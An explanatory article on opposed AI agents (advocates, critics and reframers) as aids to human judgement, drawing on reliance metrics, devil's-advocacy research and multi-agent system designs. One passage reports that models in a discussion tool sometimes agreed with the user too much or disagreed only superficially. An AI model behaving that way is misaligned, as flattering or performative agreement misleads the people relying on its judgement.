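# Opposed AI agents as an aid to human judgement

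## What are opposed AI agents, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Opposed AI agents are language models assigned to argue against each other. One defends an answer and another attacks it, or two defend rival answers, and a person reads the exchange and decides. Developers build such systems because a single AI adviser is sometimes wrong, and its wrong advice reads as smoothly as its right advice, so the person receiving it often cannot tell the difference. The idea draws on the practice of appointing a devil's advocate, a committee member whose job is to argue against the favoured option.

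Suppose the director of a public library system has to decide whether to approve a $1.2 million plan to put self-service kiosks in all 14 branches. A single AI adviser recommends approval because the kiosks would save $400,000 a year in staff time and pay for themselves in three years. Its answer may end with a paragraph on risks, but overall it argues for approval, and a director who suspects a flaw has to find it alone.

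With opposed agents, the director gets that same case from an advocate, and a critic replies that the savings figure assumes 80% of loans will go through the kiosks. The pilot branch reached 55%, and at that rate the saving drops to $275,000 and the payback takes more than four years. The advocate then makes a narrower case, for kiosks in only the six busiest branches. A third agent, the reframer, changes the question rather than arguing for or against the kiosks. The complaints that prompted the plan were about opening hours, so it adds the option of spending the same money on evening staff.

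In this field, an agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and takes turns acting or writing. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a simple example. A research agent with web search and local computation picks a question, carries out the study and writes the paper. A critic that runs on a different model receives the five best candidate questions, without their ranking, and returns one critique. The research agent then chooses which points to adopt. In the library case, a person makes the choice and is called the decision-maker. In experiments on debate, where two agents defend opposite answers, the decision-maker is called the judge.

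Instructions mostly determine an agent's role. *CritiqueCrew* (2026) compares a single instance of the model GPT-4o, prompted to act as an all-round design expert, to a system with separate agents for user experience, product management and engineering. Roles are opposed when the instructions require agents to give rival answers or attack another agent's work. Roles can differ without being opposed, since an engineer and a designer can both like the same mock-up.

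Products also differ in how much of the disagreement reaches the user. Microsoft added two functions to its Copilot assistant in March 2026 that show the difference, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft rolls out multi-model AI feature 'Critique' along with 'Model Council' tool* (2026). In Critique, one model drafts an answer and another reviews and refines it, so any disagreement is settled before the user sees the answer. Model Council shows the answers of several models side by side, and the user has to compare them and judge between them.

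### How experiments measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a similar sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. If a participant ends with the same wrong answer as the AI, researchers need the first answer to tell whether the AI talked the participant out of a right answer or confirmed a mistake.

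Asking people for a first answer, however, also makes them somewhat less likely to follow the AI blindly. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists it among the "cognitive forcing functions" that earlier researchers introduced to keep people from following AI too readily. Blind agreement may well be more common in offices where people read the AI's answer before forming their own than it is in the laboratory.

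Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both reduce accuracy, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Underreliance gets less attention than it deserves. In an experiment by He and colleagues, in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, participants who overestimated their own scores switched to correct advice in 27% of the cases where they should have, compared with 58% for participants who judged themselves accurately. The overestimators also did worse when the advice was wrong, keeping a right answer in 27% of cases, compared with 41%.

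*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two measures behind those percentages. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's advice when it was correct. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. A perfect decision-maker would score 1 on both. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer there cannot show whom the person relied on.

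An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 questions, each with two possible answers.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person rightly switched | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person rightly held firm | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 10 |

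The AI was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, and the person switched to its answer in 20 of those, so RAIR is 20/25, or 0.80. The person was right in the other 15 and kept their own answer in 5 of those, so RSR is 5/15, or about 0.33. The person's final answer was correct in 25 of the 40 disagreements.

The general rule follows from one fact about two-option questions: when two parties disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let D be the number of disagreements and q the share of them in which the AI is right. The AI is then right in qD cases, and a fraction RAIR of those end correct. The person was right in the remaining (1 − q)D cases, and a fraction RSR of those end correct. Add the two products and divide by D:

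share of disagreements that end correct = q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR

In the example, q is 25/40, or 0.625. The formula gives 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.33, which is also 0.625. With three or more options, the rule needs care because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong.

A person who accepted the AI's answer every time would also have got 25 of 40. Weighing the advice didn't improve the score of the person in the example, who gained five correct answers by rejecting bad advice but lost five by rejecting good advice.

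A critic might make this person hold firm against wrong advice in 9 cases out of 15 instead of 5. If the person still accepts right advice in 18 cases out of 25, the total rises to 27. If the critic makes the person doubt everything, and acceptance of right advice falls to 15 out of 25, the total drops to 24 and the critic has done harm. At this value of q, the critic must raise RSR by at least 1.67 percentage points for every point by which it lowers RAIR. The better the AI is relative to the person, the larger the required gain in RSR.

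Real values show the same trade. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people two-option prediction tasks with an AI adviser that was right 70% of the time. With a single adviser, people who predicted whether a defendant would reoffend clung to their own views: RAIR averaged 0.36 and RSR 0.73. People who predicted someone's income were readier to switch, with 0.59 and 0.49. Yet the share of disagreements that ended correct was 0.49 in one task and 0.54 in the other, close to a coin toss either way. (The formula holds exactly for each participant and only roughly for such averages, since q varies from person to person.)

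### Forty-six physicians and one adviser

A study that didn't use opposed agents illustrates the problem they are meant to solve. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages. They could then revise their own answers. CORA used an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own machines. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved.

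That average reflects 110 wrong answers that became right and 23 right answers that became wrong. The physicians accepted correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (a RAIR of 64.3%). They kept a right answer against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (an RSR of 64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. By subtraction, the remaining six harmful changes came when CORA's answer was also right, so a second look does a small amount of harm even when the advice is correct.

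Physicians refused correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for bad advice 17 times, so a critic that only makes physicians warier would address the less common error. In the 219 decisions where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, 141 ended correct. Accepting CORA's answer every time would have raised that to 171. This doesn't justify always accepting a system's answer, because a clinic rarely knows in advance how often the system will be right about its own patients.

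The smaller problem may still be the more dangerous one. Before revising their answers, physicians rated whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer. When CORA's advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no citation supporting the advice, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to support it. Physicians also made better use of good advice when they saw support for it, with a RAIR of 76.9% compared with 34.0% when they didn't. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a cue "meant to enable scrutiny can instead substitute for it".

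That reading is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is thin. Forty-eight decisions is a small sample. The researchers did not vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing the answer, so physicians already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources generously. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations or that thought again without any AI, so the results don't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations, the rest of the answer, or simply thinking again.

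### Two rival expectations

Before anyone tried opposed AI agents on a large scale, the favoured remedy was to have the AI explain its reasons so that people could spot the bad ones. This has had mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance and had often made it worse. Schemmer and colleagues did find a benefit when 199 people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and left RSR roughly unchanged.

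More recent evidence is less encouraging about whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall score by a few points, but they made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong. That improves the average when the advice is mostly right, but it doesn't help people catch the AI's mistakes.

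Opposed agents are meant to address that failure. An explanation supports the recommendation it comes with, so it doesn't help a reader who lacks the knowledge to see the flaw. A critic can point out the flaw, as with the 55% figure from the pilot branch, and checking a specific objection is much easier than coming up with one. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, draw a related contrast with tools that only prompt the user to think harder, without the AI taking a contrary stance. If critics help as hoped, RSR should rise when one joins the adviser, and RAIR should hold roughly steady, because objections to sound advice will look weak when the reader checks them.

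A sceptic would expect opposition to add only text and an appearance of rigour. The critic is also a language model, and its objections are as fluent as the advice they attack. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes from earlier work that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic, and there is no reason to expect them to treat objections differently. An agent instructed to object will also object to good plans, so readers can't judge a plan by whether it was criticised. Worse, a recommendation that survives criticism may look tested when the critic simply missed the flaw. On this view, RAIR and RSR should move in opposite directions, or stay the same while people grow more confident.

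In 44 of the physicians' 736 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and none of the 44 ended correct. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases by design, yet a critic could help most in them, because neither the physician nor CORA had the right answer. In another 473 decisions, both were right. If a critic challenged every answer and overturned just one in ten of those 473, it would lose more correct decisions than it could gain by correcting all 44.

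## What did research on human devil's advocates find?

Management researchers and psychologists studied human devil's advocates for decades before anyone gave the role to a language model. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Catholic Church began the practice in 1587, when it had one advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood.

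In management research, devil's advocacy is a fixed procedure. *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin and Shapiro, 1982) describes four steps: planners develop a plan, they present it, managers criticise it, and the group draws up a final version. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001) describes a classroom exercise in which half the group writes a proposal and the other half probes every part of it, without having to offer a plan of its own.

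Dialectical inquiry requires a rival plan. *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) proposed it because existing planning methods often failed to expose a plan's assumptions or suggest better ones. In Chanin and Shapiro's version, three members of a team work from the same data but conflicting assumptions, and each writes a separate plan. Each member has three or four minutes to present, and the team then spends about as long discussing each plan's strengths and weaknesses. Finally, the team agrees on one set of assumptions and uses it to build a joint plan, which usually differs from the three original plans.

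In the library example, a devil's advocate would attack the savings figure for the kiosks. In dialectical inquiry, a second group would assume that visitors come for help from staff rather than for quick loans, and base a complete plan on that. This takes much more work, and Cosier suggested in 1981 that criticism alone might bring the same benefit.

Researchers compared both methods with two more ordinary ways of deciding. In the expert approach, which Schwenk (1984) describes in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, managers base the decision on analyses and proposals from staff experts. This approach is the closest human equivalent of a single AI adviser. In consensus-seeking, group members exchange ideas freely, look for common ground and settle on a decision everyone can accept.

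### Better plans, less contented groups

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, the two conflict methods, produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that the conflict methods also led to better decisions among fast-rising middle managers, but that members were less willing to accept those decisions. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions faster, and their members reacted more favourably.

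*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) points out that the 1986 experiment relied on judges to rate the groups' assumptions and plans, so "better" here means rated higher by those judges. A judge may prefer a plan that has visibly been argued over, whether or not it would work.

A business game avoids this problem by producing results that researchers can count. Chanin and Shapiro had 51 teams of students run simulated firms for twelve quarters. Teams using the dialectical method made profits of about $1 million, compared with $808,000 for those using devil's advocacy and $438,000 for those with no set procedure. But the researchers assigned whole class sections to each method, and each method had only two sections, so one unusual class could have shifted the result a lot.

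The loss of goodwill may not be inevitable. When Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a business game instead of a written case, participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, and found the structured debate exhilarating. The study had only four student groups and two groups of managers per method, so it is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's report, while dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over one. In a later experiment, Valacich and Schwenk (1995, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*) found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

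It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse with 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* and found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy. One difference Fjermestad notes is that managers led the process in the field studies but not in the experiments.

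### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

All of these studies used people who were assigned to disagree. Researchers call this contrived dissent, as opposed to authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the view. Nemeth objects that contrived dissent lacks what makes disagreement useful.

Nemeth and three graduate students began the first test in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three were scripted. In one version, all three agreed with the participant. In the others, one of them made the same word-for-word argument for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had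 asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. The devil's advocate group listed more thoughts defending their original position and, in Nemeth's account, seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along". Psychologists call this effect bolstering.

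Perhaps participants doubted that the advocate was sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by comparing a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. The group knew that one advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position and that another agreed with it, but did not know the third's real view. In every case, an accomplice typed the same scripted comments over eight rounds of discussion of a management problem. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

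The sincere dissenter prompted more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three advocates, who did equally poorly. One advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, everyone knew it, and the words matched the sincere dissenter's exactly. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked this advocate to argue the position, and that was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position. Someone playing a role also doesn't show the courage that sincere disagreement takes.

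These experiments support a narrower conclusion than Nemeth's claim that devil's advocacy fails. The reported bolstering is relative to people who faced a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent. Neither experiment measured whether people reached a correct decision. A compensation award has no right answer, and a longer list of solutions doesn't guarantee a better choice from it. Devil's advocacy could beat consensus, as Schweiger found, and still be much less effective than sincere dissent.

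In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in an experiment on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups either agreed from the start or contained a real minority, and some used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at whether each group sought out information that supported its favoured option and neglected the rest. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy, and the groups' confidence helped to explain the difference. Summarising this line of research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy does reduce the bias, but by less than genuine dissent.

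Real dissent and a devil's advocate can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that, over a series of decisions, groups with both became less likely to keep putting money into a losing course of action. An assigned critic may be most useful for getting a group to consider doubts that somebody already has.

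### Hidden profiles

To test whether dissent makes decisions more accurate, researchers need a task with a right answer that a group could reach but usually doesn't. In one such task, called a hidden profile, each member holds part of the information, and each part on its own points to the wrong option. The members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose a long-distance pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes of similar weight, some good and some bad. Everyone knew the good points of candidates A, B and D, but their bad points were scattered among the members. For candidate C, the best of the four, it was nearly the other way round.

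| | A, B and D (each) | C |
|---|---|---|
| What one member knows | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the three know together | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

In trials before the experiment, 87% of students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share. In the experiment, participants studied their information and stated a preference. The researchers used those preferences to form the groups, which let them separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was already right. They analysed 135 groups.

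| Group | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members preferred different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The 26% is striking because nobody in those groups began with the right answer, yet disagreeing over wrong ones made them more likely to find it. Recordings of the discussions suggest that dissent helped by making groups discuss more. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups without it, and brought up 71% of the available information rather than 54%. The members of one unanimous group stopped as soon as they found that their preferences matched, without exchanging any information. Because the groups that disagreed talked more about everything, they also talked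 more about C, and this accounted statistically for their advantage.

Of the 46 groups that disagreed but had no supporter of C, 34 still hired the wrong pilot, and the difference from the unanimous groups was barely statistically significant. An earlier hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that few of its groups had the intended pattern of opinions. The evidence for the jump to 62% is stronger, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to prefer C, so those who preferred C on partial information may also have been better judges of pilots.

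### What might carry over to AI agents

None of these experiments used AI, so they offer only hypotheses about opposed agents. The most discouraging is that people will respond to an AI critic as Nemeth's participants responded to the devil's advocate. An agent that argues a side because it was instructed to is a contrived dissenter, and the user usually knows this. If Nemeth is right, users will read its objections and become more confident in what they already thought. The 2001 experiment suggests that using a model that had independently reached the opposing view wouldn't help if the user also knew it had been told to object.

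This kind of bolstering would be easy to mistake for good judgement, because it would raise RSR even as it lowered RAIR. An experiment that measured only resistance to bad advice would make the critic look successful. A cleaner test would show people identical objections, described as coming either from a model told to disagree or from one that reached a different answer unprompted. Nemeth's participants read scripted text on a screen, much as people read a chatbot's output.

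A more hopeful hypothesis is that an AI agent could voice the dissent that people often keep to themselves. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues list fear of being judged and pressure to conform among the reasons people stay silent. An AI agent has no standing in the group to lose, so it can tell a director that a favourite project is a mistake as often as anyone likes. It may also cause less resentment than a colleague would, which would reduce the loss of satisfaction that Schweiger found. But an agent that risks nothing by objecting could also be easy to ignore. A junior manager who risks their reputation to object shows the others that someone takes the problem seriously, which an agent that objects to everything can't do.

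In the hidden-profile studies, disagreement helped groups because it drew out facts that only some members had. Two agents working from the same documents have no such facts to exchange, although one may find something the other missed. Opposition should therefore help more when the agents have different sources, or when their argument prompts the decision-maker to contribute information neither agent had. In the library case, the director might know which branches have regular visitors who can't use a touchscreen.

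It also matters who works out the opposing case. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing a memo against each stock they have decided to buy and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter, because writing the memo makes the staff think through the case against their own choice. An AI agent could write the same memo in a minute, but the staff would not have worked out the arguments themselves.

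## How are agents with opposing roles built to generate, criticise and reframe work?

A developer who builds opposing agents from language models has to decide in advance what each agent's job is, what it sees, whether the agents write at the same time or in turn, how many rounds they get, what ends the exchange, and whether anyone merges the results. A manager who appoints a devil's advocate can leave much of this unsaid, because everyone knows roughly what an objection is, who has read the budget and when the meeting has to end.

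A developer first chooses the agent's role. They can train a model for it by rewarding the model whenever its side wins an argument, but writing a prompt is far cheaper.

### Three jobs and their instructions

Generation adds options, criticism tests an option that someone has already proposed, and reframing changes the question or the criteria. Each job needs its own instruction and its own form of output. For the library director with the kiosk plan, they might look like this:

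| Job | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Propose several ways to spend up to $1.2 million on the library's service. For each, give the cost, the benefit and the assumption it depends on most. | Separate options in the same format |
| Criticism | Find the assumption in this plan that would do most damage if it were false. Cite a document that casts doubt on it. If you find nothing serious, say so. | One objection to one claim, with its source, or "no objection" |
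| Reframing | State the problem this plan tries to solve. Check the evidence that the library has this problem. If the evidence points elsewhere, propose a better question. | A new question, the reason for it, and an option that the old question left out |

Google's AI co-scientist generates research hypotheses on a large scale. A scientist types in a research goal. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, a generation agent then searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, a reflection agent reviews them as a peer reviewer would, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament of simulated scientific debates. An evolution agent revises hypotheses by simplifying them, extending them or borrowing from others, and the system passes common reasons for winning and losing back to the other agents.

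The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard formula, a hypothesis with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the result was a surprise. This gives the scientist a ranked list instead of a pile. But the rating only records how often a hypothesis wins arguments in front of a language model, and a wrong idea with a good story behind it could climb a long way.

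A critic's output format matters as much as its instructions. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises on machining titanium rotor blades and includes a critic. The critic returns one of three verdicts: accept, revise or escalate. It accepts a recommendation only if the recommendation answers the question, every number comes from a calculation tool, every rule has a source, and the proposed adjustment is physically plausible and within safety limits. If the verdict is "revise", the critic sends the work back with a new instruction. If it is "escalate", a person receives the draft, the checks it failed and a short list of the information the system still needs.

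A verdict like this is easier to act on than a paragraph of misgivings. It also lets the critic approve good work, which partly addresses the worry that an agent told to object will object to everything.

Hoang and colleagues tested the critic by running 450 queries with and without it, after deleting some of the hints about which tools to use. The critic raised the average score for choosing the right tools from 0.29 to 0.67 out of 1. The test involved no machinists, so it can't show whether the critic would improve their decisions.

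Reframing is the hardest of the three jobs to specify. *Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (Abdali, Solodko and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a usable method, which it borrows from the philosopher Hegel. A model first writes a view. It is then prompted to write an opposing view from the position of someone who has noticed a defect in the first and wants to correct it. The prompt lists the kinds of defect to look for, such as undefined terms or examples that the view ignores. Finally, the model writes a third view that explains where the first two agree and conflict.

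Abdali and colleagues also state formally what the third view must do. Treat the first view as a set of claims T, the opposing view as a set A, and the third view as a set S. S must be consistent, it must keep everything T and A have in common, and it must not be contained in either of them:

S ⊇ T ∩ A, S ⊄ T, S ⊄ A

The last two conditions are a useful first test for reframing, but they aren't sufficient. Putting kiosks in six branches instead of 14 is a new plan, but it is still based on the assumption that the library's problem is the cost of lending books. The evening-staff option introduces a claim that neither the advocate nor the critic had made, that visitors mostly complain about opening hours, and changes the question to fit that claim.

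It is not known whether the recipe produces good reframing. Most of the measured gains are on questions with fixed answers. On one set of school maths problems, for example, GPT-4o scored 88.4% with the recipe and 85.2% with the best competing method, but maths problems leave nothing to reframe. For open-ended ideas, Abdali and colleagues had other language models vote on whether each third view was valid and new.

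### What each agent sees and when it writes

The hidden-profile experiments suggest giving the agents different documents. The library's advocate could get the supplier's proposal, the critic the pilot branch's report, and the reframer the complaints file. However, the advocate's first case will then be weaker than it had to be, and the director may waste time on a plan that the pilot report would have immediately ruled out.

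It can also help to hide one agent's opinions from another. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* hid the research agent's ranking from the critic, so the critic couldn't simply defer to it. In the Hegelian method, the step that writes the opposing view receives only the original view, and the step that writes the third view receives both.

At the other extreme, *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a discussion tool in which a user and two language models take turns under a moderator, and everyone sees the whole conversation. One of the 12 people who tried it said that the models sometimes agreed with the user too much. Turkstra and colleagues add that the models may also disagree superficially to look oppositional. This is probably partly because the models are prompted to be polite, constructive and ready to compromise, and neither is given a position to defend.

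Agents can write simultaneously or in sequence. Simultaneous writing suits generation and voting, because no answer can influence another. The models that vote in the Hegelian method do so separately, and the process continues only if a majority finds the third view valid and a majority finds it new. (Separate votes can still be wrong together if the models make correlated errors.)

Criticism has to follow the work it addresses, so it matters which agent argues last. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a single language model as both judge and defence lawyer. The judge reads the facts of a criminal case and makes a first ruling, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge rules again. No prosecutor answers the lawyer, so the defence always makes the last argument before the second ruling.

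Prompts are a poor way to enforce turn-taking. The moderator in ArgsBase had trouble following the rules about who could speak, so Turkstra and colleagues moved some of them into code. The code stops anyone from speaking twice in a row and gives the user at least one of every three turns. The moderator picks the next speaker only when no coded rule applies.

### When the argument stops and who sums it up

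A case in Jeong and Lee's system has at most three stages, which test whether the act was a crime, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, then whether the defendant was responsible for it. The lawyer gets one objection at each stage, and the first acquittal ends the case.

Most decisions have no such structure, so developers set a limit. The manufacturing critic can ask for only a fixed number of revisions and must escalate if the work still fails a check after that. Escalating is a better default than accepting whatever exists when time runs out. Some systems go further and bring in the critic only in response to a trigger, such as early agreement.

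Letting an agent decide when to end a discussion is riskier. Kostka and Chudziak (2025), in *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had an "orchestrator" do this in a system for choosing technology investments. In the versions without a critic, it kept ending the discussion before the agents had covered all the important points. ArgsBase has the opposite problem, and its users asked for a button to end the conversation.

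After the last round, a system can merge the arguments into one answer or keep them separate. Kostka and Chudziak's "integrator" writes a single recommendation, so the decision-maker may not learn how much the agents disagreed. In ArgsBase, a background agent maintains a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments, but the tool never issues a verdict. All 12 users said the tool helped them consider several perspectives, but Turkstra and colleagues did not score decisions or compare the tool with an ordinary chatbot.

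### A decision graph that the person can change

If the director's budget changes halfway through a long argument, some of the conclusions no longer hold, and a transcript doesn't show which ones. The system can start again, which wastes work and may change conclusions that were fine, or it can carry on with no guarantee that the agents will notice the outdated ones.

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) stores an argument as a graph. The nodes are pieces of evidence, assumptions, constraints, claims, objections, options and risks, and the links record which nodes support or attack which others. A claim can have several independent sets of supporting reasons, and it stands as long as at least one set is intact. The system marks a claim as weakened if it loses some of its sets, and as stale if it loses all of them.

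A claim with an objection against it stays contested until someone deals with the objection, no matter how many agents support the claim. Agents also can't turn a claim into evidence by repeating it, because evidence must come from an outside source.

The person can step in at any turn to add, retract, replace, challenge or confirm a node, change priorities, settle an objection or overrule the recommendation. In Manivannan's example, a company cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. The system drops the plan that relied on paid advertising, keeps the separate case for regional partnerships, leaves the legal conclusions unchanged, and calls back only the specialist agents whose work the cut affects. Those agents see only the part of the graph relevant to them, plus open objections and excerpts from the evidence. For contested, high-stakes points, the system also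 calls a sceptic, which looks for shared assumptions, missing evidence and counterexamples.

To compare the options that meet every hard constraint, BoardroomAI calculates a score:

score = Σ (weight × benefit) − Σ (severity × probability × loss)

The person approves the weights. The agents' votes are recorded but don't enter the score, so three agents that favour an option can't outvote one good objection. The system stops when the reasons behind the decision are up to date, the hard constraints are settled, and each objection has been answered, accepted as a reservation or left for the person to deal with later. The final document contains the recommendation, the alternatives, the assumptions and a minority report on what would change the recommendation.

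This design is careful but has had very little testing. Across 600 computer-generated changes to graphs with every link in place, the method found exactly the nodes that needed updating while inspecting only 14.6% of all nodes. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links at random, the method found the exact set in only 60% of cases, and agents that build a graph from a real discussion will surely miss some links.

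In a trial with AI agents on 12 invented business cases, the selective method reached a valid decision in six. It abstained in the other six because the agents hadn't received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria to justify a choice. Rerunning the whole discussion produced a valid decision every time. Manivannan has proposed a fix but not tested it, and no study has tested the system with human participants.

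### One decision from start to finish

The invented example below combines parts of these systems. The library director wants to know whether to put kiosks in all 14 branches.

1. **Set the question.** The director enters the plan, the sources and the hard limits. *Output:* "Approve kiosks in 14 branches? Limit: $1.2 million."

2. **Generate.** Two agents propose options without seeing each other's work. *Output:* "A: kiosks in all 14 branches. Costs $1.2 million, saves $400,000 a year. Depends on 80% of loans going through kiosks." "B: borrowing by phone app. Costs $1.4 million with the new catalogue software it needs." The system removes B because it breaks the limit.

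3. **Criticise.** The critic reads option A and the pilot report. *Output:* "Revise. The 80% has no source. The pilot branch reached 55%, at which A saves $275,000 a year and pays for itself in 4.4 years."

4. **Revise.** The advocate answers the objection. *Output:* "A2: kiosks in the six busiest branches, which handle 60% of loans. Costs $514,000, saves $165,000 a year at 55% use, pays for itself in 3.1 years."

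5. **Reframe.** The reframer reads the original question and the complaints, but not the advocate's case. *Output:* "Better question: what do visitors want the library to fix? Of 310 complaints, 212 concern opening hours and 31 concern queues. C: evening staff in six branches, at $252,000 a year."

6. **Criticise the new option.** *Output:* "Escalate. Nobody has counted how many people would come after 6 p.m., and C costs money every year."

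7. **Let the director step in.** The director lowers the limit to $600,000. The system removes A and keeps A2, C and the pilot figures as they were.

8. **Stop and report.** Each remaining objection has an answer or is waiting for the director, so the exchange ends and the director sees this:

| | Kiosks in six branches | Evening staff in six branches |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How can we lend books for less? | How can we open when people want to come? |
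| Cost | $514,000 once | $252,000 a year, so the limit covers two years |
| Best argument | Saves $165,000 a year at the pilot's rate of use | 212 of 310 complaints are about opening hours |
| Open objection | One pilot branch may not be typical | Nobody has measured evening demand |
| What would change the case | Use below about 34% pushes the payback past five years | A trial evening that attracts few visitors |

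Step 6 is easy to forget. Without it, the reframer's option would be the only one to reach the director without being criticised, and it would look stronger than it is.

The table includes no recommendation because the two options serve different priorities. No score can rank them until the director says how much saving money matters compared with opening later.

### Does the role matter, or just the second agent?

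Adding a critic gives the system both an agent with a particular job and a second look at its own work. Jeong and Lee's experiments help to separate these two changes. Their tests measured a language model's verdicts, and no person decided any of the cases.

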